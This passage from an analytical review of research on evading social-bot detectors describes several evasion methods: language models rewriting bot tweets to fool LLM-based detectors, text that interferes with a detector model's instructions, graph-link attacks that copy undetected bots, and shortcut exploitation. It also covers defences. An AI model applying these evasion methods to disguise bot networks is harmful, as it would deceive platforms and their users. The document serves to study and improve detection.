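*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) applies the same approach to wording. A language model first learns from real users' tweets, then writes several candidate sets of tweets for each bot. A detector estimates how likely the account is to be human with each set, and further rounds of training use these estimates to make the tweets harder to detect.

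### When a detector learns the wrong cue

A text detector may also have weaknesses from its training data. If most of the bots in the data happen to sound cheerful and most of the humans complain, a model can score well by judging tone, although tone has nothing to do with whether software runs an account. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that merely coincides with the label. An operator who discovers the cue can evade the detector by changing the tone of the posts without changing their message.

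In *Bot Meets Shortcut* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Zheng, Wan and colleagues deliberately built such coincidences into training data. They used other language models to identify four attributes of users' posts, then chose training accounts so that each attribute matched the label.

| Attribute | Bots in the training data | Humans in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive | Negative |
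| Topic | Daily life | Pop culture or sport |
| Emotion | Anticipation or optimism | Joy |
| Values | Reputation, pleasure, achievement, personal security | Independent thought, getting on with others, security of society |

The experiments tested one attribute at a time on Cresci-15, Cresci-17 and TwiBot-20, with equal numbers of bots and humans. In a reversed test, bots had the attribute value that humans had in training, and vice versa. In a neutral test, the attribute was unrelated to whether an account was a bot.

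The text detector used RoBERTa vectors and a small classifier. With ordinary training data from TwiBot-20, it classified 68.2% of accounts correctly in the reversed sentiment test. After training on cheerful bots and negative humans, it classified only 5.1% correctly. An accuracy that far below 50% means the detector was sorting accounts almost entirely by tone. In the neutral test it scored 52.3%, barely better than guessing.

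The study's headline figure is an average relative drop in accuracy of 32%. A fall from 68.5% to 52.3%, for example, is a relative drop of 24%. The average combines reversed tests, in which the text detector's accuracy fell by about 50%, with neutral tests, in which it fell by about 17%. The neutral figure better indicates what happens when a misleading cue disappears, while the reversed figure is closer to what an operator could achieve by exploiting the cue.

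Adding network data did not prevent the problem. A version of BotRGCN that combined the text vectors with follow links fell from 71.0% to 6.0% in the reversed sentiment test on TwiBot-20. Its average drop across all tests was 30%, compared with 33% for the text detector. The links contained other evidence about the accounts, but the model could fit its training data more easily using the biased text.

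Shortcuts reduced accuracy less where the real evidence was stronger. When Zheng and colleagues tied topic to the label on Cresci-15, the text detector's accuracy in the reversed test fell only from 98.5% to 94.1%. Bots in that dataset are easy to recognise by other means, so the model relied less on topic.

The experiment is deliberately extreme, because every bot in the biased training data had one attribute and every human had the other. Correlations in real data are weaker, and Zheng and colleagues found little difference between the topics of bots and humans in Cresci-17. The results show that these detectors will use a shortcut if it perfectly separates bots from humans in the training data, but they don't show how much the detectors in use today depend on shortcuts.

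In some of the tests, the detectors also became more confident as their accuracy fell. This poor calibration, a mismatch between a detector's scores and how often it is right, could cause errors in a system that combines several detectors, because an incorrect text model with a score of 0.95 can outweigh a correct metadata model with a score of 0.6.

### How far the remedies worked

To break the link between attribute and label, Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite training posts. It changed the tone, for example, but as few words as possible. They used the rewritten posts in three ways:

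- **Within an account:** with five posts per account, an algorithm tried all 32 combinations of original and rewritten posts and kept the most balanced one.
- **Across the dataset:** about half the bots and half the humans kept their original posts, and the rest got rewritten ones.
- **In the language model:** the researchers trained RoBERTa further on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten posts, so that its vectors would depend less on the attribute.

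They report an average relative improvement of 56%, but much of it comes from very low starting points. On TwiBot-20, retraining RoBERTa raised accuracy in the reversed sentiment test from 5.1% to 41.5%, a relative improvement of 715% that still leaves it below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table therefore gives the text detector's absolute accuracies, averaged over the four attributes, with the retrained RoBERTa in the last column.

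| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Biased training | Biased training, RoBERTa retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15, reversed | 96% | 75% | 84% |
| Cresci-15, neutral | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Cresci-17, reversed | 91% | 49% | 75% |
| Cresci-17, neutral | 90% | 73% | 84% |
| TwiBot-20, reversed | 68% | 13% | 46% |
| TwiBot-20, neutral | 68% | 53% | 60% |

In the neutral tests, retraining recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on Cresci-15, two thirds on Cresci-17 and half on TwiBot-20. The simpler remedies sometimes lowered accuracy further. When BotRGCN had learned to rely on topic in TwiBot-20, its accuracy in the reversed test was 18.7%. Balancing posts within accounts lowered this to 16.3%, and balancing them across the dataset lowered it to 10.6%, while retraining the language model raised it to 62.5%.

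All three remedies also require the defender to know which attribute to change, because the rewriting instructions name it. For example, a defender who has not noticed that the bots in the training data are unusually cheerful will not think to balance their tone.

### Rewriting posts with a language model

The program Katyal used to disguise posts changed surface features such as links and capitals, but not vocabulary or topic. A language model can change all of these. Orenstein and Birman (August 2026) tested this in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, using language models as both attackers and detectors.

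The experiment used 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20. The detectors were three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, without special training. Each received an account's metadata and all its tweets in one prompt and answered with a single word, human or bot. Before any attack, Llama classified 90.8% of accounts correctly and Gemma 89.3%. Mistral labeled nearly every account human and detected only 4.5% of the bots, so its results as a detector mean little.

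The same three models then rewrote the bots' tweets in four ways. In the simplest, the attacker asked for tweets that sounded more legitimate. The others added example tweets, guidance from a bot classifier, or guidance about sentiment and topic. The attacker could not see inside the detector. These methods build on a 2024 study by Shangbin Feng and co-workers, described in the section on attackers who alter several kinds of evidence. Each row below averages the results for the three models.

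| Rewriting method | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: bots caught | Llama: accuracy | Llama: bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Simple request | 64% | 34% | 81% | 77% |
| With example tweets | 64% | 36% | 89% | 91% |
| Guided by a classifier | 57% | 22% | 86% | 88% |
| Guided by sentiment and topic | 57% | 22% | 82% | 78% |

Accuracy understates the damage because half of the accounts are human and the attack doesn't change them. When Gemma's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%, the share of bots it caught fell from 87% to 22%. In the worst case, when Mistral rewrote the tweets with guidance about sentiment and topic, Gemma caught 6.5% of the bots and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the humans, so its answers gave almost no information about which accounts were bots.

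Mistral was the worst detector but the most effective attacker on average. An operator therefore may not need a model that detects bots well to write tweets that evade detection.

The attack changed only the tweets, yet Gemma missed most of the bots even though the prompt still included follower counts, creation dates and verified status. A detector may thus receive two modalities but make little use of the second, let alone check whether they agree. Katyal's random forest performed almost as well when he disguised the text, but it had learned from labelled accounts to rely on account history. Gemma had not been trained on how much weight to give a creation date against hundreds of tweets.

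It is hard to tell how much the metadata and the tweets each contributed without tests that removed one or the other. Llama received the same metadata as Gemma and was much more robust to the attack. It may have relied more on the metadata, but it was also more likely to label any account a bot. Before the attack, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of humans, compared with Gemma's 8%, so rewritten bots had to look more human to avoid detection.

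The size of the falls is also uncertain. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the test without any attack about six months later, Gemma's accuracy was 79.5% instead of 89.3% and Llama's was 84.9% instead of 90.8%. They suggest that model updates may explain this. Conditions also seem to have varied between the attack tests, because Llama wrongly flagged between 11.8% and 17.6% of humans, depending on the test, although rewriting bots' tweets should not affect its answers about humans. Differences between runs could explain much of Llama's fall of 2 to 10 percentage points, but could hardly explain Gemma's fall of 25 to 32.

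In a poster on the same work, Orenstein and Birman warn that the models' training data may have included TwiBot-20, since the dataset came out in 2021 and the models date from 2023 and 2024. They argue that this might inflate the starting accuracy but would not affect the comparison before and after an attack. However, it could also affect the comparison if a model partly recognised accounts from their original tweets, because rewriting the tweets would remove that match as well as the signs of automation.

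An attack counted as successful if the detector's answer changed from bot to human, even if the rewritten tweet no longer advertised what the bot was promoting. If some rewrites removed the sales pitch, those attacks would be less useful to an operator than the table suggests.

### Why warning the detector helped little

The simplest defence was to warn the detector that someone might have manipulated the tweets. Orenstein and Birman tried the warning alone, with examples of manipulated tweets, and with a list of signs such as repetition, formal tone and sudden changes of topic. They tested these warnings against only one of the four rewriting methods, the simple request.

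| Warning to the detector | Llama: accuracy | Llama: bots caught | Llama: humans flagged | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: bots caught | Gemma: humans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 77% | 15% | 64% | 34% | 6% |
| Plain warning | 79% | 95% | 36% | 63% | 42% | 16% |
| With examples | 84% | 93% | 24% | 58% | 22% | 6% |
| With a list of signs | 85% | 92% | 21% | 56% | 18% | 6% |

With the plain warning, Llama caught 18 more of every 100 bots but wrongly flagged 21 more of every 100 humans, much as it would with a lower threshold. The list of signs worked better, raising Llama's accuracy by 4 points. The same list made Gemma worse, perhaps because the rewritten tweets no longer showed the signs and Gemma treated their absence as evidence that the author was human.

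The models also did poorly when asked directly whether tweets had been rewritten. Llama, the best of the three with a plain instruction, identified between 80% and 92% of the rewritten accounts, depending on which model had rewritten them, but it also labelled 37% of untouched accounts as rewritten. The instruction listed overly formal language as a clue, and many real people write formally.

Orenstein and Birman responded with LSABRE, an ensemble of several models and prompts. Some of them vote on whether an account's input looks manipulated. If the vote is yes, the system adds defensive instructions to the prompt before the final classification. Otherwise, it classifies the account without those instructions. The vote is based on signs of tampering in the input and does not measure whether the posts fit the profile, so LSABRE does not check consistency between modalities.

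The LSABRE ensemble reached 86.2% accuracy under attack, caught 85.5% of the bots and wrongly flagged 13% of the humans. The best single-model defence reached about 82% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 17% of the humans. The researchers chose LSABRE's members based on how well they performed against the same attacks, which probably favours the ensemble. For rewriting, they selected members using only the simple request, so LSABRE's performance against the guided methods is less certain.

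They compare the 86.2% with 72.5% for undefended detectors, but the 72.5% is an average of Llama and Gemma over all the rewriting attacks. Llama alone averaged about 85% on those attacks with no defence, so much of the apparent gain against rewriting could come from relying on Llama instead of Gemma. LSABRE has more to offer when attackers put text in a post that interferes with the language model's instructions. Such attacks cut both Llama and Gemma to between 42% and 57% accuracy.

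## Changing network links

An operator can rewrite a profile or a post without anyone's cooperation, but a link always involves a second account. Researchers therefore often describe links as the hardest evidence to fake. Whether this is true depends on the link's direction and how the detector uses it.

### How neighbours change an account's score

A graph neural network updates each account's vector in a step called message passing. One common form is

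h′ᵥ = σ( W₁hᵥ + W₂ · (1/|N(v)|) · Σ hᵤ ), summed over all u in N(v)

Here hᵥ is the current vector of account v, N(v) is the set of accounts linked to it, and |N(v)| is their number. The network multiplies the account's own vector by one learned matrix, W₁, and the average of its neighbours' vectors by another, W₂. It then adds the two results and applies a simple function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

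Suppose each vector is a single number, a bot score based on profile and posts. A bot scores 0.8 and has four neighbours that each score 0.9. If the network weights the account's score and its neighbours' average equally, the new score is 0.85. The bot then links to four ordinary people who each score 0.1. Its neighbours' average falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and its new score falls to 0.65, although its profile and posts have not changed. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would now classify it as human.

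The effect of adding a link depends on how many links the account already has. One new neighbour with a score of 0.1 lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5 if the bot had one neighbour, but only to 0.89 if it had 100. If the bot had none, the new neighbour's score becomes the average. Some detectors take a separate average for each type of link, so the first link of a new type can have a large effect even on an account with many links.

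### Links that need someone's consent

Petra can follow four real hikers in a minute for free. The operator can also make the 180 sister accounts follow Petra, one another or anyone else. But the operator can't make a hiker follow Petra back or change the links between two strangers. Buying followers only partly solves this problem, because message passing will raise Petra's bot score if the sellers' accounts look like bots.

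*BoCloak* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) measured how limits on which links a bot can change affect attacks on a detector. It tested four standard attacks on BotRGCN, using sets of 50 bots that the detector had classified correctly. Each attack searches for the link change most likely to make the detector misclassify the target. Without limits, a single change disguised between 72% and 84% of the targeted bots in TwiBot-22. When a bot could change only its own links and could not gain human followers, the same attacks succeeded 4% to 9% of the time. Choosing a link at random succeeded 5% of the time, so the standard attacks were hardly better than chance under these limits.

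The limits also ruled out changes to other people's links, so the ban on human followers may not explain the whole fall. Mukherjee and colleagues report another sign that human followers matter: a single one can mislead BotRGCN in 81.5% of cases. But they got this figure by counting the links of bots already in TwiBot-22, without adding followers to test the effect. Bots that attract human followers may also have more convincing profiles and posts, which would help them evade detection even without those followers.

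### One helper account, one link

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early network-based attack on bot detectors, in which the attacker adds one new account and one new link. The goal is for the detector to classify both the target bot and the new helper account as human. The attacker has no access to the detector and instead trains a substitute on public data. A neural network uses the substitute to calculate a suitable vector for the helper and choose its link. Another step then converts the vector back into profile values.

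The helper account has no followers or text and is at most 100 days old. It follows either the target or one of the target's neighbours, so the attack needs nobody's consent. But its profile may show that it follows up to 5,000 accounts, while the graph contains only one link from it. On a real platform the count and the links would have to match, and a detector with complete link data could check whether they do.

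The attack transferred to four GNN detectors on Cresci-15 and on five parts of TwiBot-22 that each contain about 50,000 accounts. The last two columns below come from ablations, one in which the helper copied the target's own vector and one in which the program chose the helper's link at random from the target's neighbourhood.

| Detector | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-22 | TwiBot-22, helper copies target | TwiBot-22, random link |
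|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.8% |
| HGT | 94.8% | 89.4% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| R-GCN | 95.7% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

These percentages are the share of target bots that the detector classified as human after the attack. Wang and colleagues don't report how many it missed before the attack, but the ablations suggest that the number was large on TwiBot-22. A helper that copies the target shouldn't make the target look more human, yet Simple-HGN and R-GCN still classified about 75% of the targets as human. The copies passed as human 61% to 73% of the time. The most likely explanation is that these two detectors already missed most of the bots and the attack added little.

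The Cresci-15 results are more convincing, because GNN detectors normally catch nearly all of its bots. Designing the helper also made it harder to detect. On TwiBot-22, the detectors flagged 3% to 13% of the designed helpers, compared with 27% to 39% of the copies. Choosing the link carefully made almost no difference to either result.

### Two hundred bots working together

*RoBCtrl* models an operator who uses 200 accounts to make a detector misclassify a set of targets. Of these, 100 are simple automated bots and 50 are "cyborgs" with fuller profiles and more connections. A diffusion model generates the other 50. It adds noise to a real user's features and then removes it, which produces a slightly altered copy of that user.

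The attack chooses links by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn together by trial and error. A separate program controls each type of bot and proposes links between its bots and the targets. After each link, the programs receive a reward of +1 if a substitute detector misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not. The operator could create these links without anyone's consent by having the bots follow the targets. However, the graph has only one type of link, so it does not distinguish following someone from being followed.

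The added links amounted to 4% of the existing total in TwiBot-20 and MGTAB-Large (the version of MGTAB with unlabelled accounts), or a little over 9,000 in each. They amounted to 15% in Cresci-15 (about 2,100 links) and 0.35% in MGTAB (about 6,000). The researchers tested six general-purpose GNNs, none designed for bot detection. The table gives the accuracy of two: GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE, which uses a random sample of neighbours.

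| Dataset | Detector | No attack | Random links | RoBCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | GAT | 85.5% | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| TwiBot-20 | GraphSAGE | 85.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| MGTAB-Large | GAT | 83.4% | 83.0% | 72.2% |
| MGTAB-Large | GraphSAGE | 86.5% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Cresci-15 | GAT | 92.0% | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| Cresci-15 | GraphSAGE | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| MGTAB | GAT | 73.0% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
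| MGTAB | GraphSAGE | 85.7% | 85.1% | 83.4% |

The attack lowered the six detectors' scores by 29 to 49 percentage points on Cresci-15 but by at most 7 on MGTAB. The researchers attribute this difference to how densely the accounts are linked. Cresci-15 has fewer than three links per account, so adding a few can completely change an account's neighbourhood. MGTAB has about 167 per account, so the added links have little effect.

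That explanation fits the arithmetic of averages, but the MGTAB results are weak evidence for it. About 73% of MGTAB's labelled accounts are human, so a program that called every account human would match GAT's accuracy before the attack. This means GAT had little detection ability for the attack to reduce. A second experiment in the same paper gave very different results, with GAT's accuracy on MGTAB falling from 84.4% to 74.2% after the attack and another detector, APPNP, losing 32 points. The dense network may have protected the detectors much less than the table suggests.

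On the two large graphs, GraphSAGE lost slightly more accuracy to random links than to the optimised attack. The researchers suggest that its sampling discards most of the few added links. This accidental defence failed on the small Cresci-15 graph.

It is also unclear how much these results would help a bot operator. The attack's reward counts any misclassification of a target by the substitute, and accuracy falls just as much when a detector flags a human as when it misses a bot. GAT's 54.1% accuracy on TwiBot-20 is slightly below the score from labeling every account a bot. Flagging thousands of real users might force a platform to turn off its detector, but an operator who wants to stay hidden benefits only from missed bots, and the paper does not report those separately.

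Despite their complexity, the accounts generated by the diffusion model lowered accuracy only slightly in some tests. With automated bots alone, GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell to 59.5%. Adding cyborgs lowered it to 54.4%, and adding the generated accounts as well lowered it to 54.1%. The generated accounts had a larger effect in some other tests, such as GCN on Cresci-15, where they lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 63.2%.

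### Copying a bot that the detector misses

BoCloak, which Mukherjee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, has a narrower aim than RoBCtrl. It changes one, three or five links to try to get a single detected bot classified as human. The attacker has the public graph and its labels but can't query the detector.

The method compares neighbourhoods by optimal transport, which measures the cheapest way to turn one collection of things into another. Suppose a bot follows a hiker and a spammer, while a human follows a hiker and a newspaper. Each followed account carries half the weight of its neighbourhood. Moving weight between the two hikers costs 0 per unit, from the spammer to the newspaper 4, from the bot's hiker to the newspaper 1, and from the spammer to the human's hiker 5. Matching hiker with hiker and spammer with newspaper costs 0.5 × 0 + 0.5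 × 4 = 2. The other matching costs 3, so the distance between the neighbourhoods is 2. In general, it is

D = min Σ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight moved from neighbour i to neighbour j and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit. BoCloak learns the costs from data, using features such as each neighbour's age, number of links and content, so that bots' neighbourhoods end up far from humans'. It also adds a term that makes the calculation faster and more stable.

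For each bot, the program subtracts the distance to the nearest other bot from the distance to the nearest human. A small or negative result means that the bot's neighbourhood looks human. Among these bots, the program looks for ones that the detector already misclassifies. A real operator would have to guess which ones these are by seeing which accounts the platform leaves active. The target copies from one of them the links that matter most in the comparison with a human. It is not allowed to copy human followers, but the published algorithm lets it copy bot followers, which may belong to someone else.

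The results below are for BotRGCN. BotSim-24 is a 2025 dataset in which language models run simulated bots. The third column gives the result of the best of the four standard attacks under the same limits.

| Dataset | Links changed | Best standard attack | Random links | BoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 1 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 99.3% |
| Cresci-15 | 5 | 22.5% | 12.0% | 99.7% |
| TwiBot-22 | 1 | 9.3% | 5.1% | 86.7% |
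| TwiBot-22 | 5 | 24.7% | 11.3% | 94.0% |
| BotSim-24 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| BotSim-24 | 5 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 99.3% |

With one link, BoCloak also deceived GAT and another graph detector, S-HGN, between 89% and 97% of the time on all three datasets. Unlike the rates in Wang's experiment, these count only bots that the detector had caught before the attack, so bots it had already missed can't inflate them.

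However, before the attack adds any links, it also replaces the target's features with those of the bot it is copying, except for features that depend on time, such as account age. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the features as fixed when they discuss the study's limitations, but their algorithm includes this step. The budget of one to five links doesn't count these feature changes. At least one of the rival attacks could change only links, so the comparison is uneven.

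This makes the high success rates less surprising. A bot that takes on the profile, text features and key links of an account the detector already misses should often pass too. The experiments don't include a version that copies only the links or only the features, so we can't tell how much each contributed. With five links, removing the part of the training that places missed bots close to humans cut success on TwiBot-22 from 94% to 22%. The choice of bot to copy therefore matters a great deal, but it determines both the features and the links, so this result doesn't separate their effects either.

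These tests don't measure whether copying becomes easier to detect when many bots do it, because the researchers reset the network after each target and the detector never faced many copies at once. Where possible, they copied each model bot at most three times, reasoning that a platform that finds one copy may find the others. Detectors that look for suspicious similarity across groups might find such copies more easily than BotRGCN does.

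### Why general defences helped little

Mukherjee and colleagues also added three general GNN defences to the detectors. GNNGuard compares the features of linked accounts, removes links between dissimilar ones and reweights the rest. GRAND randomly hides some accounts' features during training and trains the network to make consistent predictions despite the missing features. RobustGCN represents each account by a range of possible vectors and gives less weight to neighbours whose range is wide. The table shows how often BoCloak still succeeded against BotRGCN.

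| Dataset | Links changed | No defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| TwiBot-22 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| TwiBot-22 | 5 | 94% | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| BotSim-24 | 1 | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| BotSim-24 | 5 | 99% | 79% | 92% | 66% |

With 50 targets per test, each bot accounts for two percentage points, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. The exception is BotSim-24 with five links, where RobustGCN stopped about a third of the attacks and GNNGuard a fifth. Each defence also lowered BotRGCN's F1 when there was no attack, from 0.96 to about 0.91 on BotSim-24 and from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.56 on TwiBot-22.

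GNNGuard measures similarity by the features, which the operator can change. This weakens an idea that otherwise seems well suited to the problem, since a link between a spam bot and a hiker looks suspicious. In the earlier example with one number for outdoor content and one for money, Petra's average post vector was (0.9, 0.1). GNNGuard uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Petra's similarity is 0.99 to a real hiker at (1, 0) and 0.11 to an account at (0, 1) that posts only about cryptocurrency.

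The experiments used a threshold of 0.1, so GNNGuard would keep both links. A threshold of 0.5 would make things worse, because GNNGuard would remove the link to the cryptocurrency account and keep the one to the hiker, making Petra's neighbourhood look more human than before.

Links between dissimilar accounts are also common in ordinary networks. People follow newspapers, companies and celebrities whose accounts differ greatly from their own, and these links may help a detector recognise these people as human. Bots deliberately add more such links. *BotTrans* (2025) describes bots that hide by interacting indiscriminately with humans, so linked accounts often belong to different classes. Removing every dissimilar link would discard useful evidence as well as the links bots add to hide.

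GNNGuard compares one account with another, whereas a consistency check compares the modalities of a single account. None of the detectors in these three studies has a consistency check, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. Linking a bot to unsuitable accounts could create a mismatch between its links and its posts, which such a check might detect. But BoCloak copies features and links from the same account, so the two may still be consistent after the attack.

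### Random links are a weak test

Researchers who propose a new detector often test its robustness by adding links at random. The tests of BotMoE do this, as do those of RMNP, a detector described in the section on comparing the verdicts of separate detectors. Random links are easy to generate and imitate incomplete or noisy data fairly well, but they are a poor imitation of an operator who chooses whom to follow.

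The bot in the earlier example has four neighbours that score 0.9. If it adds four random accounts from a population with an average score of 0.5, its neighbourhood average falls to 0.7. If it adds four accounts that score 0.1, the average falls to 0.5. Most random links may also miss the accounts being tested. In the RoBCtrl experiment on TwiBot-20, about 9,100 random links spread over nearly 230,000 accounts would reach only about one account in thirteen. RoBCtrl attached its links to the targets, so its 31-point effect on GAT, compared with 0.2 points for random links, reflects this targeting as well as a better choice of links.

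An optimised attack can also be a weaker test than random changes. In the *RoBCtrl* study, FGA, a standard gradient attack, lowered the detectors' accuracy on Cresci-15 by about one point or less, which was less than random links did. In the BoCloak study, FGA made BotRGCN misclassify 97% of its targets on the same dataset when the attack could change any one link. The two studies used different detectors, measures and budgets, but a defender who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated FGA.

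Mukherjee and colleagues also tested new bots, which start without links. The next table compares random links with BoCloak's links for a new bot tested against BotRGCN.

| Links | TwiBot-22, random | TwiBot-22, BoCloak | BotSim-24, random | BotSim-24, BoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 98.1% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Up to 5 | 36.7% | 97.2% | 3.3% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 22.0% | 67.5% |

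The detector resisted one random link 87% of the time but missed nearly every new bot with one carefully chosen link, although those bots again had copied features too. An attacker on TwiBot-22 who added 20 links did not need to choose them carefully.

The likely reason is that a new bot's links make up its entire neighbourhood. About 86% of TwiBot-22's accounts are human, so 20 random links would connect the bot to about 17 humans. Cresci-15 gave almost the same result for a different reason. Its bots have 0.22 links on average and its humans about five, so having 20 links makes an account look human. In BotSim-24, the average bot already has 19 links and the average human 59, so adding 20 roughly random links does not disguise a bot. The result of a robustness test with random links therefore depends heavily on how many links it adds and to what kind of account.

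### Are links the hardest evidence to fake?

The three studies support this claim only for links that need a human's consent. Following someone is about as easy as changing a profile picture. On TwiBot-22, 20 random follows were enough to hide almost any new bot from BotRGCN. Links among an operator's own accounts are nearly as easy to create, but they connect each account to neighbours that may look like bots.

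Human followers are harder to obtain, and the standard attacks lost most of their effectiveness without them. Some bots do attract them, and Cresci's third wave of bots already had many. None of the three studies measured how much money or time an operator would need to attract human followers, so it is unclear whether they are harder to fake than an old account with a genuine history.

A detector benefits from this difference only if it uses the direction of links. In a graph with a single type of link, Petra following a hiker counts the same as the hiker following Petra, so the operator can have Petra follow people instead of doing the harder work of attracting human followers. Separating the two directions is not enough by itself. BotRGCN uses separate weights for each, and BoCloak still defeated it without adding any human followers. The detector would also have to learn to give little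 weight to whom an account follows, and ordinary training won't teach it this if the bots in the data have not yet started to follow people who make them look genuine.

Some reinforcement-learning bots also adjust their links and activity together, as discussed in the section on attackers who alter several kinds of evidence.

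## Measuring agreement inside a single neural network

A consistency check measures how well an account's profile, posts and links fit together. Two early detectors, BIC (2022) and BotMoE (2023), measured this using the attention weights that their networks already calculated to combine evidence.

### What attention weights are

Attention lets a network update one vector with information from others and decide how much to take from each. Suppose a detector has three vectors for Petra, one each for links, text and metadata. The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update the text vector, it compares the text query with all three keys. Each comparison is a dot product, which is large when the query and the key point in the same direction. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For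 all the vectors at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key.

If the text query scores 2 with its own key and 0 with the other two, softmax raises e to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their total. Text gets a weight of 0.79, and links and metadata get about 0.11 each. The new text vector is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Repeating this for links and metadata produces the attention matrix, a table of nine weights whose rows each add up to 1. Transformer networks run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

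The matrix looks like a ready-made measure of agreement. If evidence that fits together gets high weights, low weights between Petra's posts and links might indicate a mismatch. BIC and BotMoE therefore pass the matrix to the final classifier, which can learn whether certain patterns of weights are typical of bots.

### BIC: comparing an account's posts

Lei and colleagues designed BIC for bots that hide a few malicious posts among many stolen ones. A transformer reads the profile description and up to 200 posts, so the attention matrix has up to 201 rows and columns. BIC shrinks this matrix by keeping only the largest weight in each block and converts the result into a consistency vector. The classifier receives this vector along with one vector for text and one for the graph.

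BIC's consistency vector therefore compares posts with one another. It could help detect Petra's one cryptocurrency post among nine about hiking. But it would not directly reveal a bot whose posts all look like those of one real hiker and whose followers are all bots, because it does not compare posts with links.

Text and links meet in a separate part of the network, which mixes their vectors:

h′ = a·h + (1 − a)·g

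g′ = b·g + (1 − b)·h

Here h is the text vector, g is the graph vector, and the network calculates the weights a and b from dot products, much as in attention. BIC does this twice. The exchange lets each modality influence the other, but it does not measure whether they agree.

To show that the consistency vector is informative, Lei and colleagues clustered accounts using it alone. They compared the clusters with the true labels using the V-measure, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The score was 0.43 on Cresci-15 and 0.33 on TwiBot-20, so the vector carries information about which accounts are bots. However, BIC learned to produce this vector from labelled accounts, so it would tend to separate bots from humans whether or not it measured consistency. For example, it may partly reflect how much an account posts, because BIC pads timelines of fewer than 200 posts with vectors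 of zeros.

The ablations say more about the exchange than about the consistency vector.

| Detector | Cresci-15 accuracy | TwiBot-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 98.35% | 87.61% |
| BIC without the exchange | 95.89% | 85.97% |
| BIC without the text vector | 96.86% | 85.78% |
| BIC without the graph vector | 97.16% | 85.44% |
| RGT | 97.15% | 86.57% |

RGT, the strongest baseline in the comparison, is a GNN without a consistency check. BIC without the exchange still used text, links and the consistency vector, but it did worse than RGT on both datasets. BIC's lead therefore depends on the exchange. None of these versions removes only the consistency vector, so its contribution is unknown.

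Lei and colleagues also tested BIC on newer bots. They took 5,000 human and 5,000 bot accounts connected with the pandemic from the collection behind TwiBot-22, trained the detectors on 80% of them and tested them on the other 2,000. BIC's accuracy was 67.25% and RGT's was 66.95%, a difference of six accounts. In a test of this size, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 67% by about one percentage point.

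BIC's lead in F1 was larger, 67.78% to 64.48%. If half of the test accounts were bots, these figures imply that BIC caught about 690 of the 1,000 bots and RGT about 600, but that BIC also wrongly flagged about 345 humans, compared with RGT's 260. Lowering RGT's threshold for flagging an account might have had much the same effect. The result is weak evidence that BIC recognises newer bots better, and it does not show whether the consistency vector contributed.

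### BotMoE: comparing text, links and metadata

BotMoE, by Liu and colleagues, has one encoder each for metadata, text and links, and compares the three modalities with one another. The link encoder is a GNN, and its input for each account already includes metadata, the profile description and posts. False metadata can therefore affect both the metadata vector and the graph vector.

Each of the three vectors then goes to a mixture of experts, a set of small networks that can specialise in different communities of users. A gate scores the experts, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights:

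G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(W_g x, k))

z = Σⱼ G(x)ⱼ Eⱼ(x)

Here x is the vector for one modality, W_g is a learned matrix and Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j. If two experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, z is 70% of the first output plus 30% of the second. This part of BotMoE accounts for differences in how bots behave across topics such as sport and politics, and does not check consistency.

A transformer then updates the three results by attention:

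{z̃ᵍ, z̃ᵗ, z̃ᵐ} = TRM({zᵍ, zᵗ, zᵐ})

The letters g, t and m stand for graph, text and metadata. BotMoE also takes the transformer's attention matrix M, reduces its size, runs a small learned filter ω over it and arranges the output as a single vector:

z_con = flatten(sample(M) ∗ ω)

This is the consistency vector. The last step joins it to the other three and calculates the result y:

y = W_o [z̃ᵍ, z̃ᵗ, z̃ᵐ, z_con] + b_o

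BotMoE's final layer is only a weighted sum, so the consistency vector, z_con, can raise an account's bot score when attention follows a certain pattern. But it can't shift weight from the metadata to the links when the metadata are false. That adjustment would have to happen in the transformer, which would work the same way without z_con.

### Giving bots human features

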